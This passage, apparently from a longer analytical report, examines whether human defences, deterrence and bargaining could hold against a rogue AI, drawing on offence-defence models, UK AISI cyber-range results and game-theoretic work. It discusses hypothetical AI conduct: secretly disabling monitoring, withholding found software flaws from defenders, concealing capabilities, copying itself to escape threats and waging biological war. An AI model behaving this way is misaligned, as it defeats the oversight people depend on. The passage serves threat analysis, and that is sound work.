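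Aveggio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a RAND study in August 2025. As *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises it, attackers benefit from the speed of disease and the lower cost of attack, and they can choose among many pathogens and try again if they fail. Defenders' only advantage is better access to money, laboratories and knowledge, which they might lose against an AI that was the best biologist in the world.

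Amodei's reasoning applies best to defences that people have to organise after an attack. An air filter that is already running needs no such response, and it works on both new and old airborne germs, so defenders don't have to guess which pathogen the attacker will choose. The main remaining problem, still a very large one, is paying for the equipment and installing it everywhere.

His preferred alternative is prevention, but safeguards that stop a model from helping human users do little against a rogue AI. Compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which Amodei also supports, could still hinder it.

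The long run may be more hopeful, because a germ can't infect someone it never reaches, however well an attacker designs it. In the extreme case, people could live behind barriers like those of a maximum-containment laboratory, except that these would keep germs out rather than in. This might protect them even against a very capable attacker, provided the barriers stayed intact and food kept arriving. But living this way would demand extraordinary sacrifices, especially from children, and a society that had to do it for decades would have lost a great deal. Doing it for a few months while scientists developed a vaccine would be far easier to justify.

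### Preventing extinction and preventing mass death

Refuges could do a lot to prevent extinction but almost nothing to prevent mass death. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could restore the species. Well-stocked shelters for ten thousand people would exceed that number, but they would protect only about one in 800,000 of the people alive today.

Preventing mass death requires protecting nearly everyone. Measures that fail to push R below 1 can still save many lives by slowing the disease until a vaccine arrives, and by keeping hospitals, farms and water systems staffed in the meantime. The RAND plan to equip vital workers mainly helps keep these services staffed. It directly protects about one American in 20, but everyone else depends on those workers.

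A disease that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, far more than any war has, but would leave humanity far from extinction. An attacker would have to reach every isolated community to kill everyone, so defence is likely to be better at preventing extinction than mass death. An argument that extinction is unlikely therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about the risk of mass death.

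Survival wouldn't guarantee recovery either. If an AI had killed nearly everyone and could maintain its own machines, it might not need to search for the last shelters. It could expand its factories and armies until the survivors had no realistic chance of taking back control. Protecting a larger share of the population makes this less likely, because more people would be left to repair infrastructure and fight back.

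## Whether attack beats defence against a capable opponent

A filter can stop a germ no matter how clever the germ's designer was. But the more general pessimistic argument is that attack is easier than defence when the opponent is very capable. Whether this is true of an advanced AI depends on what the AI is trying to do, how many chances it gets, and what happens when it fails.

### What the balance measures

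The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending, which scholars of war usually express as a ratio of costs. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, the balance favours defence; if those costs are reversed, it favours offence.

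In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance rather than "the" balance, because it depends on the objective, the form of conflict and who is fighting. A hacker who wants money from any hospital can pick the one with the worst security, while a hacker who wants to shut down one particular power station can't switch to an easier target. Likewise, it is much easier for an AI to black out a city for a day than to stop anyone from ever reaching its data centres. Calling a technology "offensive" therefore only makes sense if we say who is using it against whom.

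Two opponents also have two balances between them, since either could be the attacker. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the blog The Course Correct, gives an example with two invented countries. The first must spend three times as much on attack as its rival spends on defence, and six times as much on defence as its rival spends on attack. It is at a disadvantage either way, but less so when it attacks. People might be in this position if they could destroy an AI's data centres fairly cheaply but couldn't protect themselves from its weapons.

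The blog also warns that a defence against one enemy can help another. For example, a company might fortify its data centres against foreign spies and saboteurs. If the AI inside then rebelled, the same fortifications would make it harder for people to stop it.

### One success or twenty

People often say that a defender has to succeed every time because an attacker needs to succeed only once. *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, the campaign group PauseAI's case for not building very powerful AI, applies this to software, where an attacker needs only one flaw, so the defender has to find them all.

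Suppose an attacker tries 100 independent routes into a system and the defender blocks each one 99 per cent of the time. The chance that the defender blocks all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so at least one attack gets through about 63 per cent of the time.

Suppose the attacker's plan has 20 steps, and each step has an independent 10 per cent chance of being noticed. The attacker has to avoid notice at every step to keep the plan hidden, and the chance of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

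*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer networks and nine that defenders do. The first list includes "Attackers only need one success", and the second includes "Attackers must penetrate all defenses". Both can be true, because the first applies when an attacker can choose among several routes and loses little by failing, while the second applies when an attacker must complete every step and will be stopped if defenders notice any one of them.

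Defenders also have to act on what they notice. If they ignored half the warning signs in the second example, they would fail to stop the plan about 36 per cent of the time. A very capable AI could also greatly improve its chance of staying hidden by making each step less noticeable, as with the 20 helpers it might hire for a biological attack.

Most real attacks combine the two patterns, because the attacker can try many times but has to get past several barriers each time. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), models this in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025). If each barrier fails with probability p, there are n barriers, and the attacker makes N independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

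L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With barriers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks, the formula gives these results.

| Barriers | Chance of a breach in 100 attempts | Chance of a breach in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 4 | 1% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 1% |

Lohn's main result is that two more barriers are enough to offset a hundredfold increase in attempts. That is good news for defenders, because an AI could easily make thousands of attempts, but the result depends heavily on the barriers being independent.

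### When the chances are not independent

If all the attempts use the same trick, they will probably all fail or all succeed. If a defence stops that trick 99 per cent of the time, a hundred identical attacks have about a 1 per cent chance of success, compared with 63 per cent for a hundred independent ones. Lohn points out that today's self-spreading programs mostly work like this. An AI that could invent a different attack each time would not have this limitation.

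Barriers can also share a weakness. Three independent barriers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks let through one in 1,000. If the same flaw defeats all three, they let through one in ten, so the second and third add nothing. A company that buys three security products running on the same faulty operating system could be in this position without knowing it.

Shared weaknesses in monitoring also help the attacker, because a single failure can hide every step of a plan. In the 20-step example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI has secretly disabled the monitoring system. A working system has a 20 per cent chance of catching each step, and a disabled one catches nothing. The average chance of detection is still 10 per cent per step, but the whole plan now stays hidden about 51 per cent of the time instead of 12.

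Attackers may also learn from failure. Lohn models an attacker who keeps each barrier open after breaking it once, so every attempt brings it closer to success and defenders have to catch it before it finishes. In his example, each of 15 barriers takes about 20 attempts to break, and defenders have a 5 per cent chance of detecting each attempt. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that any of them gets through all the barriers is below 5 per cent. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

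The same sensitivity can hurt defenders. If the detection rate in Lohn's example fell from 5 to 2.5 per cent, a breach would be almost certain under his formula. He also assumes that attackers don't tell each other what they have learned, because defenders might overhear and repair the damage. This assumption is reasonable for rival criminals, but copies of one AI would have much less reason to keep secrets from each other.

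Speed matters for similar reasons. Suppose an intruder has to pass ten barriers and defenders take a day, on average, to notice it. In Lohn's model, an intruder that needs a day for each barrier gets through unnoticed about once in 22,000 attempts. If it needs an hour for each, it gets through unnoticed 66 per cent of the time. If defenders also became 24 times faster, the odds for each attempt would return to about one in 22,000, though the attacker could make more attempts in a year.

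Lohn has since become more worried. In December 2025 he published an opinion piece, *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*. CSET's page for it describes his concern that layered defence may break down against attackers who adapt and operate on a large scale. This is consistent with his formulas, in which layered defence fails if the barriers are weak or detection is poor.

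### What happens when both sides invest more

If AI makes attackers and defenders equally better at their work, it may seem that nothing should change. Garfinkel and Dafoe show why it might. They imagine software with a fixed number of flaws, N, that nobody has found yet. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, and the average number of these is

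A × (N − D) ÷ N

For software with ten flaws, equal effort by both sides gives the following results.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows about, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search more for flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides mostly find different ones. Later, the defender benefits because few unfixed flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

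Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps along a border where an attacker can concentrate its troops. A large enough army can cover the whole border, with the advantage of fighting from prepared positions. France's Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. They think the defenders would plausibly have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

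The pattern appears when the defence has gaps at low levels of spending, the defender can eventually close them all, each point holds once it is fully defended, and the attacker can't win without breaking through somewhere. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, since a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and interceptors work 90 per cent of the time, ten missiles produce one hit on average and 1,000 produce 100, so the defender's position keeps getting worse as both sides buy more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of drones could favour either side.

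In their model, even a brilliant attacker has nothing left to find once defenders have fixed every flaw. But defenders have to get very close to that point, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If software has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 99 per cent of them, defenders miss 100, and the attacker can still use 99 of those.

The model also treats greater skill as greater effort. This could be badly wrong if the AI is much more capable than anything the defenders have. If 5 per cent of the flaws were too subtle for the defenders' tools to find, the defenders would never find more than 95 per cent of all the flaws, no matter how much they spent.

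### Socher's case for cheap intelligence

Richard Socher, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, makes a more optimistic argument in *AI Safety Paradox*. He assumes any system has a large but finite number of weaknesses. If defenders have a budget B and it costs c to protect against each weakness, they can protect against B ÷ c of them. As AI makes intelligence cheaper, c falls until the defenders can afford to protect against every weakness. He expects this to help in biology and computer security.

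For example, defenders with a budget of $1 billion and a million weaknesses could cover a tenth of them at $10,000 each, or all of them at $1,000 each. A cheaper attack wouldn't help the attacker once every weakness was covered.

Socher acknowledges that his argument fails if the number of weaknesses is infinite, or if attackers can cut their costs massively and defenders can't. He thinks defenders usually have more money, since people will pay more to be saved from a deadly virus than anyone spends on making one. His estimate that only about 40,000 kinds of virus could be viable comes from an AI agent's analysis, so it is weak evidence.

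The main difficulty is that intelligence accounts for only part of c. Suppose protecting against a weakness costs $10,000 for analysis and $5,000 for installation. Even if AI made the analysis free, the $1 billion budget would cover only 200,000 of the million weaknesses. This is a bigger problem for buildings, where someone has to put in the filters, than for software, where installing a repair can be almost free.

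### Delays, surprises and untrustworthy defenders

Both Socher's argument and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leave out the time it takes to put a defence in place. PauseAI points out that developers have to write and publish a repair, and then users have to install it, which can take months. Attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. If people discover 100 flaws a month and take a month to repair each, about 100 known flaws are unrepaired at any time. If AI increases discovery tenfold and repairs take just as long, the number rises to 1,000. Defenders would have to repair each flaw in three days to get back to 100.

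In the policy brief *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn explains that repairs are often slow because machines have to be restarted and because a faulty repair can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent. Attackers can tolerate mistakes much better than defenders can. If an AI gets 99 per cent of its work right, an attacker may not care about the rest, but a defender who uses it to make 10,000 changes will make 100 bad ones. Lohn recommends funding ways to repair systems while they run and rewarding AI developers for reliability as well as new abilities.

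Organisations with old equipment and few security staff will have the most trouble keeping up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that a shortage of skilled attackers has limited the number of attacks so far, and that AI could remove this limit. A hospital that has been safe because no competent hacker had time to attack it could lose that protection.

Defenders might get a head start if developers gave them the best models first. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that in 2026 similar abilities took 4 to 7 months to reach models that anyone can download, down from 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. This is enough time to repair a lot of software but not to rebuild a power grid. Defenders would have no head start if the most advanced model were itself the rogue AI.

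Unknown technologies cause a different problem. PauseAI and Demski both worry that a superintelligence might use methods people can't think of. In Socher's terms, the list of weaknesses would include some that the defenders have never thought of. Garfinkel and Dafoe also accept that a new technology can create a new kind of conflict, with its own balance between attack and defence.

Some defences work even if nobody predicts the attack, so ignorance of future weapons doesn't show that attack will win. A pump that workers can operate by hand can keep running after any computer attack that leaves the pump intact. Lohn recommends keeping manual controls and the skills to use them, and cutting network connections that a system doesn't need.

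Defenders are in an even worse position if they can't trust their own AI. Suppose they ask it to find every flaw in their software, and it reports all but ten, which it withholds for its own use. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders miss flaws by chance, so more searching finds more of them. But asking this AI to search for longer wouldn't reveal the ten it withheld. Defenders would have to check its work with tools it hadn't influenced, and those tools may be much weaker.

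Mathematical proofs can give defenders partial protection. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program will never do certain things, and a simple, trusted program can check the proof even if an untrustworthy AI wrote the proof. Lohn argues that even a very advanced AI couldn't defeat some parts of a system secured this way. So far, only a few small pieces of software and hardware have such proofs. A proof also can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

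### The evidence from computer security

Computer security provides the best measurements of how AI affects attack and defence, because researchers can build a realistic network and let a model attack it without hurting anyone. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, based on how long a human expert would take. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that it estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

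AISI uses simulated networks to test whether a model can complete a whole attack. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that one of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

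The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder tests. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has much stronger security, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the research part of the network in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

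The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, which may refer to a single run. It also reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the test, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

These results are alarming, but the test favoured the attacker. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, as well as some standard Windows protections that didn't run well in the simulation. A mistake in setting up the network also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Unlike most real companies, the imaginary Zero Energy used no cloud services.

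Other limitations may mean the tests understate the threat. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and says bigger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. But the centre also says the tests don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, or reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

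The absence of a security team could make a large difference. Suppose a team had a 10 per cent chance of noticing and removing the intruder at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. About 3.4 per cent of attempts would go unnoticed, and Mythos Preview's success rate would fall from 60 per cent to about 2 per cent. An AI that had to break into one particular company would probably fail, but one that could try 100 such companies and needed to get into only one would succeed about 88 per cent of the time, if the attempts were independent. At $168 each, the 100 attempts would cost less than $17,000.

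There is less evidence about what AI does for defenders. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used advanced models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own research platform. XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking it, compared Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws, and 55 per cent fewer when it could also read the source code. This suggests an advantage for companies that keep their code private, as long as nobody steals it, but not for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

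Finding a flaw is also easier to measure than repairing it safely. AISI's simulated networks test whether a model can break in, but a model that breaks in every time might still be bad at fixing the network without disrupting the company's work. The public evidence on attack is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence on repair, and the two skills may improve at different rates.

In a 2025 report summarised by CNAS (2025), an American think tank, Caleb Withers found that AI had so far mostly helped defenders but warned that more autonomous models could tip the balance towards attackers. AISI's 2026 results make that warning look well founded, at least for networks that nobody is monitoring. Lohn still seems right that there is no single answer.

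### Skill against resources

A rogue AI might be much more skilled than its opponents but have far fewer computers, less electricity and no army. Whether its skill makes up for this depends on what the AI has to do.

Skill helps most when the AI can reuse one discovery many times with almost no extra work. An AI that finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it on a million machines without doing the research again. Dubber and Lazar contrast this with physical weapons, which soon stop working without fuel, ammunition and maintenance. The Zero Energy results also suggest that skill can have a threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successors always did, so a modest difference in ability may decide whether a task is possible.

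Numbers matter more when both sides have to fight in the open. In a classic model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, where every unit can fire at any enemy unit, an army's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. To match a human army ten times its size, a robot force would need robots that were each 100 times as effective as a soldier. If units fought one at a time, ten times as effective would be enough. A clever commander would avoid an open battle, but an AI that wanted to hold a power station would eventually have to defend it.

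Thinking quickly doesn't make physical work go much faster either. Suppose a project needs 10 days of planning and 90 days of construction. An AI that plans 50 times as fast as people would finish in just over 90 days instead of 100. It might design a faster way to build, but it would still have to get the materials and test the method.

Defenders' greater resources can be decisive even inside computer networks. Lohn notes that defenders can run large AI models on their own servers to examine all activity on their systems. An intruder has to use the victim's computers or send data back to its own, and either could expose it. But this advantage disappears when the attacker can prepare elsewhere, for example by using its own machines to search open-source software for flaws.

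An AI with few resources could also use its skill to get more, by stealing money, hiring people or taking over other computers. This is probably the most dangerous way for skill to make up for a lack of equipment, because the AI wouldn't have to beat a stronger opponent using only its original resources. Each theft would give people another chance to notice the AI, but a patient one could choose the victims least likely to notice.

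Defenders can't count their data centres and networked robots as a permanent advantage, since the AI might take them over. Hand-operated pumps, printed instructions and spare transformers in a warehouse don't carry this risk, because nobody can control them over the internet.

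## Deterrence when the two sides fear different weapons

An AI that could win a war against people might still prefer not to fight one. War destroys things the winner wants, so both sides can usually do better by dividing them peacefully. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) asks whether this reasoning would hold between people and AI systems that have roughly human-level power, conflicting goals and the ability to anticipate an opponent's moves. He concludes that peace would usually be better for both, but that people and AI systems would lack much of what helps human enemies reach it.

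### Why a deal usually beats a war

Goldstein uses a model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995 to explain why rational states fight. An AI and people dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. The AI wins with probability p, so it expects p(1 − d) from fighting, and people expect (1 − p)(1 − d).

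If each side has an even chance and war destroys 20 per cent of the pot, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both sides better off than fighting. (The paper misprints the formula for the upper limit, which should be 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).)

Goldstein uses the same damage figure for both sides, but in the pessimistic argument people are much easier to hurt. Suppose war would destroy 5 per cent of what the AI won and 60 per cent of what people won (these figures are illustrative and not from his paper). The AI then expects 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 from fighting, and people expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A deal could give the AI any share from 0.475 to 0.8. People might have to settle for 0.2, half the previous minimum, but their greater vulnerability doesn't make war unavoidable.

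Those terms could leave people much worse off than they are now. If people control 95 per cent of the resources, the AI would rather fight for an expected 47.5 per cent than keep its 5 per cent, so people would have to hand over a great deal to keep the peace. Mohseni (2026) makes this the centre of his argument in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which for people may be less than they had before AI existed.

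In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as before only if their leverage exceeds the share of resources they need. Their leverage is the fraction of its output the AI would lose without human help, plus the fraction people could destroy in a conflict. If these fractions are 4 and 3 per cent, people have 7 per cent leverage, which is too little if they need 10 per cent of the resources. Their power to destroy also counts for less as the AI grows. People who can wreck ten data centres threaten a tenth of an AI that has 100, but only a thousandth of one that has 10,000. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't claim to have proved, that AI will come to need people less and that their ability to hurt it won't grow as fast as it does.

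### Disagreement about who would win

Fearon's model predicts peace only if the two sides roughly agree about their chances and trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot and each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so at least one of them is wrong. Each expects to get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the pot from fighting. No division of the pot can give both sides that much, so they fight.

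Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely with AI. Test scores don't translate into a chance of military victory, nobody has fought this kind of war before, and even an AI's designers can't fully explain how it will pursue its goals. The two sides may interpret the same evidence differently, and either may bluff. He also expects some leaders to see AI as a docile tool and assume they are certain to win. They would demand at least 0.8 of the pot, and an AI that put its chance of winning above 25 per cent would rather fight than accept the remaining 0.2.

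Human vulnerability could make this kind of war less likely, because people with a lot to lose will concede more, even when they are overconfident. If war would destroy 5 per cent of what the AI could win and 60 per cent of what people could win, and each side puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, the AI expects war to yield 0.665 of what is at stake and people expect 0.28. These add up to 0.945, which is less than the whole, so a deal is just possible.

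Better tests may not settle the matter, because an AI might hide its strength. Mohseni considers a case in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If hiding is easy enough and highly capable AIs aren't too common, all of them conceal their abilities, including those that share people's goals, so concealment would not be evidence of hostility. He advises against halting an AI based on its capability alone.

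### Shifting power

Even two sides that agree about the odds today may fight if they expect the odds to change. Suppose people and an AI are dividing ten years of output. The AI has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 per cent chance from next year, and war would destroy 20 per cent of each year's output. If people fight now, they can expect 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 years' worth of output. If they wait, they can expect only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of each later year's output from a war, so the AI can limit their share to about that. Even if it gave them everything this year, they would get about 1 + 9 × 0.08 = 1.72 years' worth in total, less than they could expect from fighting now.

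The AI could promise people 45 per cent every year, which would be better for both sides than fighting. But next year it would have little reason to keep the promise. People might therefore attack while they still have a chance, and an AI that expected this might attack first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result in a simple game. Once the AI stands to gain from confrontation, the only stable outcome is that people attack pre-emptively and the AI fights, though both would do better if people trusted it and it cooperated.

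Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts: developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI may increasingly improve AI. Fearon found that rational opponents can often reach a bargain when the change is gradual, so sudden jumps are the most dangerous.

Some deals also change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, while even a limited right to improve itself would make it stronger. Neither side can easily compromise on these terms, because a small concession now may force it to make larger ones later.

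*A high-level model of AI bargaining* argues that advanced AIs bargaining with each other might be able to make credible commitments that people can't. Such commitments might also help between an AI and people, but only if people could check that they were real, and a deceptive AI might be able to fake them.

### Limits without a treaty

Goldstein's third cause, a lack of focal points, affects how destructive a war becomes. A *focal point*, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, is a limit that both sides recognise and expect each other to respect without having agreed on it. A coastline can be a focal point because everyone can see when an army crosses it. A line drawn partway across an island would look arbitrary and invite further advances. The general expectation that nobody will use nuclear weapons is another focal point.

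Goldstein illustrates their importance with a game in which each side can fight a limited war or a total one. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each side.

| | People fight a limited war | People fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a limited war | 0.4 each | AI 0, people 0.3 |
| AI fights a total war | AI 0.3, people 0 | 0.1 each |

Suppose the AI thinks people will show restraint with probability q. Restraint gives it 0.4q on average, while total war gives it 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), so restraint is better only if q is above 50 per cent. People likewise need to think the AI is more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint. A recognised limit can give each side that confidence. Without one, both may choose total war even though both prefer mutual restraint.

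Now suppose the AI would get 0.5, not 0.3, from total war against people who hold back. Total war is then its best choice whatever people do, because it gets 0.5 instead of 0.4 if they hold back and 0.1 instead of 0 if they don't. People who understand this will also choose total war, and both sides end up with 0.1. Focal points can't solve this problem, because the AI would choose total war even if it were certain that people would hold back.

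### Biological weapons and the missing answer in kind

A biological attack could give the AI a payoff like that 0.5, because it might remove the AI's opponents and leave its machines intact. An AI that still needed human workers would gain much less.

Schelling thought a limit was easier to maintain if the other side could take an equivalent step after a violation. A state that bombs an enemy's cities, for example, has to worry about its own. But Goldstein points out that an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory. In that case, people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return for their own safety.

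In a paper on AI and nuclear weapons in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon suggests that states may refrain from using chemical and biological weapons because of mutual deterrence, arms control and practical problems such as protecting their own populations from disease. An AI that didn't need people would have no population to protect and no reason to fear being attacked with such weapons, though it might still fear losing its hardware.

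### Threatening the AI's hardware

Suppose people show restraint at first but threaten to answer a biological attack by striking the AI's data centres and power supply. If they carry out the threat, the AI gets a payoff of 0.1, as in total war. If they don't, it gets 0.5. If they carry it out with probability r, the AI's expected payoff from attacking is 0.5 − 0.4r. This is less than the 0.4 it gets from mutual restraint when r is more than 25 per cent.

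So the threat doesn't have to be certain to deter. Karl Mueller similarly argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even if people doubt a government would use nuclear weapons, a small chance of catastrophe can deter an attacker.

To retaliate, people would have to identify the attacker, reach enough of its hardware and be willing to strike. If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of being met, independent of the others, the AI would face retaliation about 34 per cent of the time, enough to deter it in this example. At 60 per cent each, the figure would be about 22 per cent, which wouldn't be enough.

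It is hard to identify who carried out a biological attack. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that a disease with a long delay before symptoms may be very difficult to trace, and that AI could spread false information about who was responsible. An AI that expected to remain anonymous would have little reason to fear retaliation.

Willingness is more complicated, because striking the AI could also badly hurt people. Suppose an outbreak killed 1 per cent of a country's population, and the only available response was a long blackout that would kill another 3 per cent. Imposing the blackout only as punishment would make no sense, and the AI would know that. But if leaders saw a 50 per cent chance of another attack that would kill 20 per cent, and the blackout would prevent it, the blackout would on average save more people than it killed.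 Mueller observes that carrying out a threat is sometimes in the threatener's own interest, which makes the threat believable.

People's threats are therefore most credible when the response would disable the AI. Cutting power to a few known data centres would do this if the AI ran nowhere else. A high-altitude nuclear explosion probably wouldn't, because it could black out much of a continent while leaving shielded processors intact. The AI could also keep each attack too small to justify such a drastic response.

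Governments could try to make their threats more believable by announcing exactly which acts would lead to retaliation, but Mueller warns that an opponent may then feel safe doing anything just short of those acts. They could also automate the response, which removes doubts about their willingness to retaliate but creates a risk of accidents. A system with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one over 20 years. The AI might also learn to disable the system, or to set it off when that suited its plans.

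A threat also gives the AI no reason to hold back if people intend to destroy it whatever it does. For this reason, Mueller treats reassurance as inseparable from deterrence. He cites Japan in 1941 as a desperate state that chose a disastrous war over an intolerable peace. Deterring a rogue AI might therefore require letting it keep running, which most plans for dealing with one aim to prevent.

Generous and colleagues doubt that retaliation could coerce a powerful AI. They argue that such an AI probably wouldn't share the incentives on which deterrence relies, and that threats may lose their force once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power. The point about copying is stronger, because an AI that needs computers to achieve its goals has something to lose and could respond to threats if people could reach enough of those computers.

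### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein recommends reducing disagreement about who would win by better measuring the abilities that matter in a conflict, studying how AI systems reach decisions, and including these systems in war games. He suggests preventing sudden power shifts by limiting how fast AI improves and stopping AI systems from improving one another. Governments could impose such limits on companies, but an AI that had already escaped would have no reason to obey them.

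He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that countries publish "price lists" for hostile acts. Each human city, for example, might correspond to a particular group of the AI's computers. This would create a focal point where none exists, but the exchange would be very unequal, because an AI could copy its files elsewhere before losing the computers and nobody can back up a city's inhabitants. Disease also wouldn't stay in one city, so to deter a biological attack, people would need to threaten a large part of the AI's total computing power.

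Goldstein considers giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Both sides could then recognise a border, and people's threats to strike the AIs' computers would be more credible because a strike would not endanger a city. But the AIs could also use the territory to build the industry they needed to survive without people. The proposal looks safer if the territory still depends on imported fuel and parts, though the AIs would then have less reason to accept it.

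Trade might also give AIs a reason to keep the peace, so Goldstein suggests letting them own property and make contracts. Mohseni objects that this works only while trade is worth more to an AI than breaking the agreement, and he expects the gains from trade to disappear as AIs stop needing people. Mohseni says that Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib accept in their work on AI rights that the most capable AIs may need nothing from people.

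Goldstein would also like AIs to take part in democratic government, because democracies almost never fight each other. But that pattern has been observed only in human societies. An AI that could make a million copies of itself might demand a million votes, and if a democracy agreed, the AI would soon control it.

Other proposals would make it harder for AIs to organise against people. For example, if developers used many different designs, the systems might struggle to cooperate. This conflicts somewhat with his suggestion that AIs should analyse information in ways similar to people, which would probably also help the AIs understand each other.

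A reader of Goldstein's online introduction to the paper doubted that people and AIs would form two unified sides. Goldstein replied that his argument requires only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. This answers the objection as it applies to his account of how a war might start. But making peace could be harder without unified sides, since a deal with one AI wouldn't bind the others, and one government couldn't promise that the rest would hold back.

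### An opponent too strong to bargain with

Goldstein excludes AIs vastly stronger than humanity, comparing such a conflict to people stepping on ant-hills. The bargaining model still allows a deal in this case, but it offers people very little. Suppose the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning, and war would destroy 0.1 per cent of the AI's expected winnings and 90 per cent of people's. By fighting, the AI would expect to get about 98.9 per cent of the resources and people 0.1 per cent. The AI would therefore reject any deal that left people more than about 1 per cent.

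One per cent of an enormously larger economy might still make people richer than they are today. Mohseni accepts that growth would make people cheaper to satisfy, but argues that this alone gives an AI that doesn't care about them no reason to do so. People also need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

Another of Goldstein's readers questioned his assumption that human-level power covers a wide range of AI capabilities. If AI passed through that range in a few months, his analysis would apply only briefly, though those months could still matter a great deal. Mohseni recommends that, while people can still halt AI's development, they set up ways to bind it to future terms, because terms negotiated later would reflect its greater power.

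A third reader thought an AI disaster might be more like a hurricane than a war with a rival, in which case there would be nobody to negotiate with. That could be true of a system that caused harm without planning. But an AI that chose biological weapons to protect its own hardware would be weighing costs and benefits, which people could try to change.

### Deterrence between states

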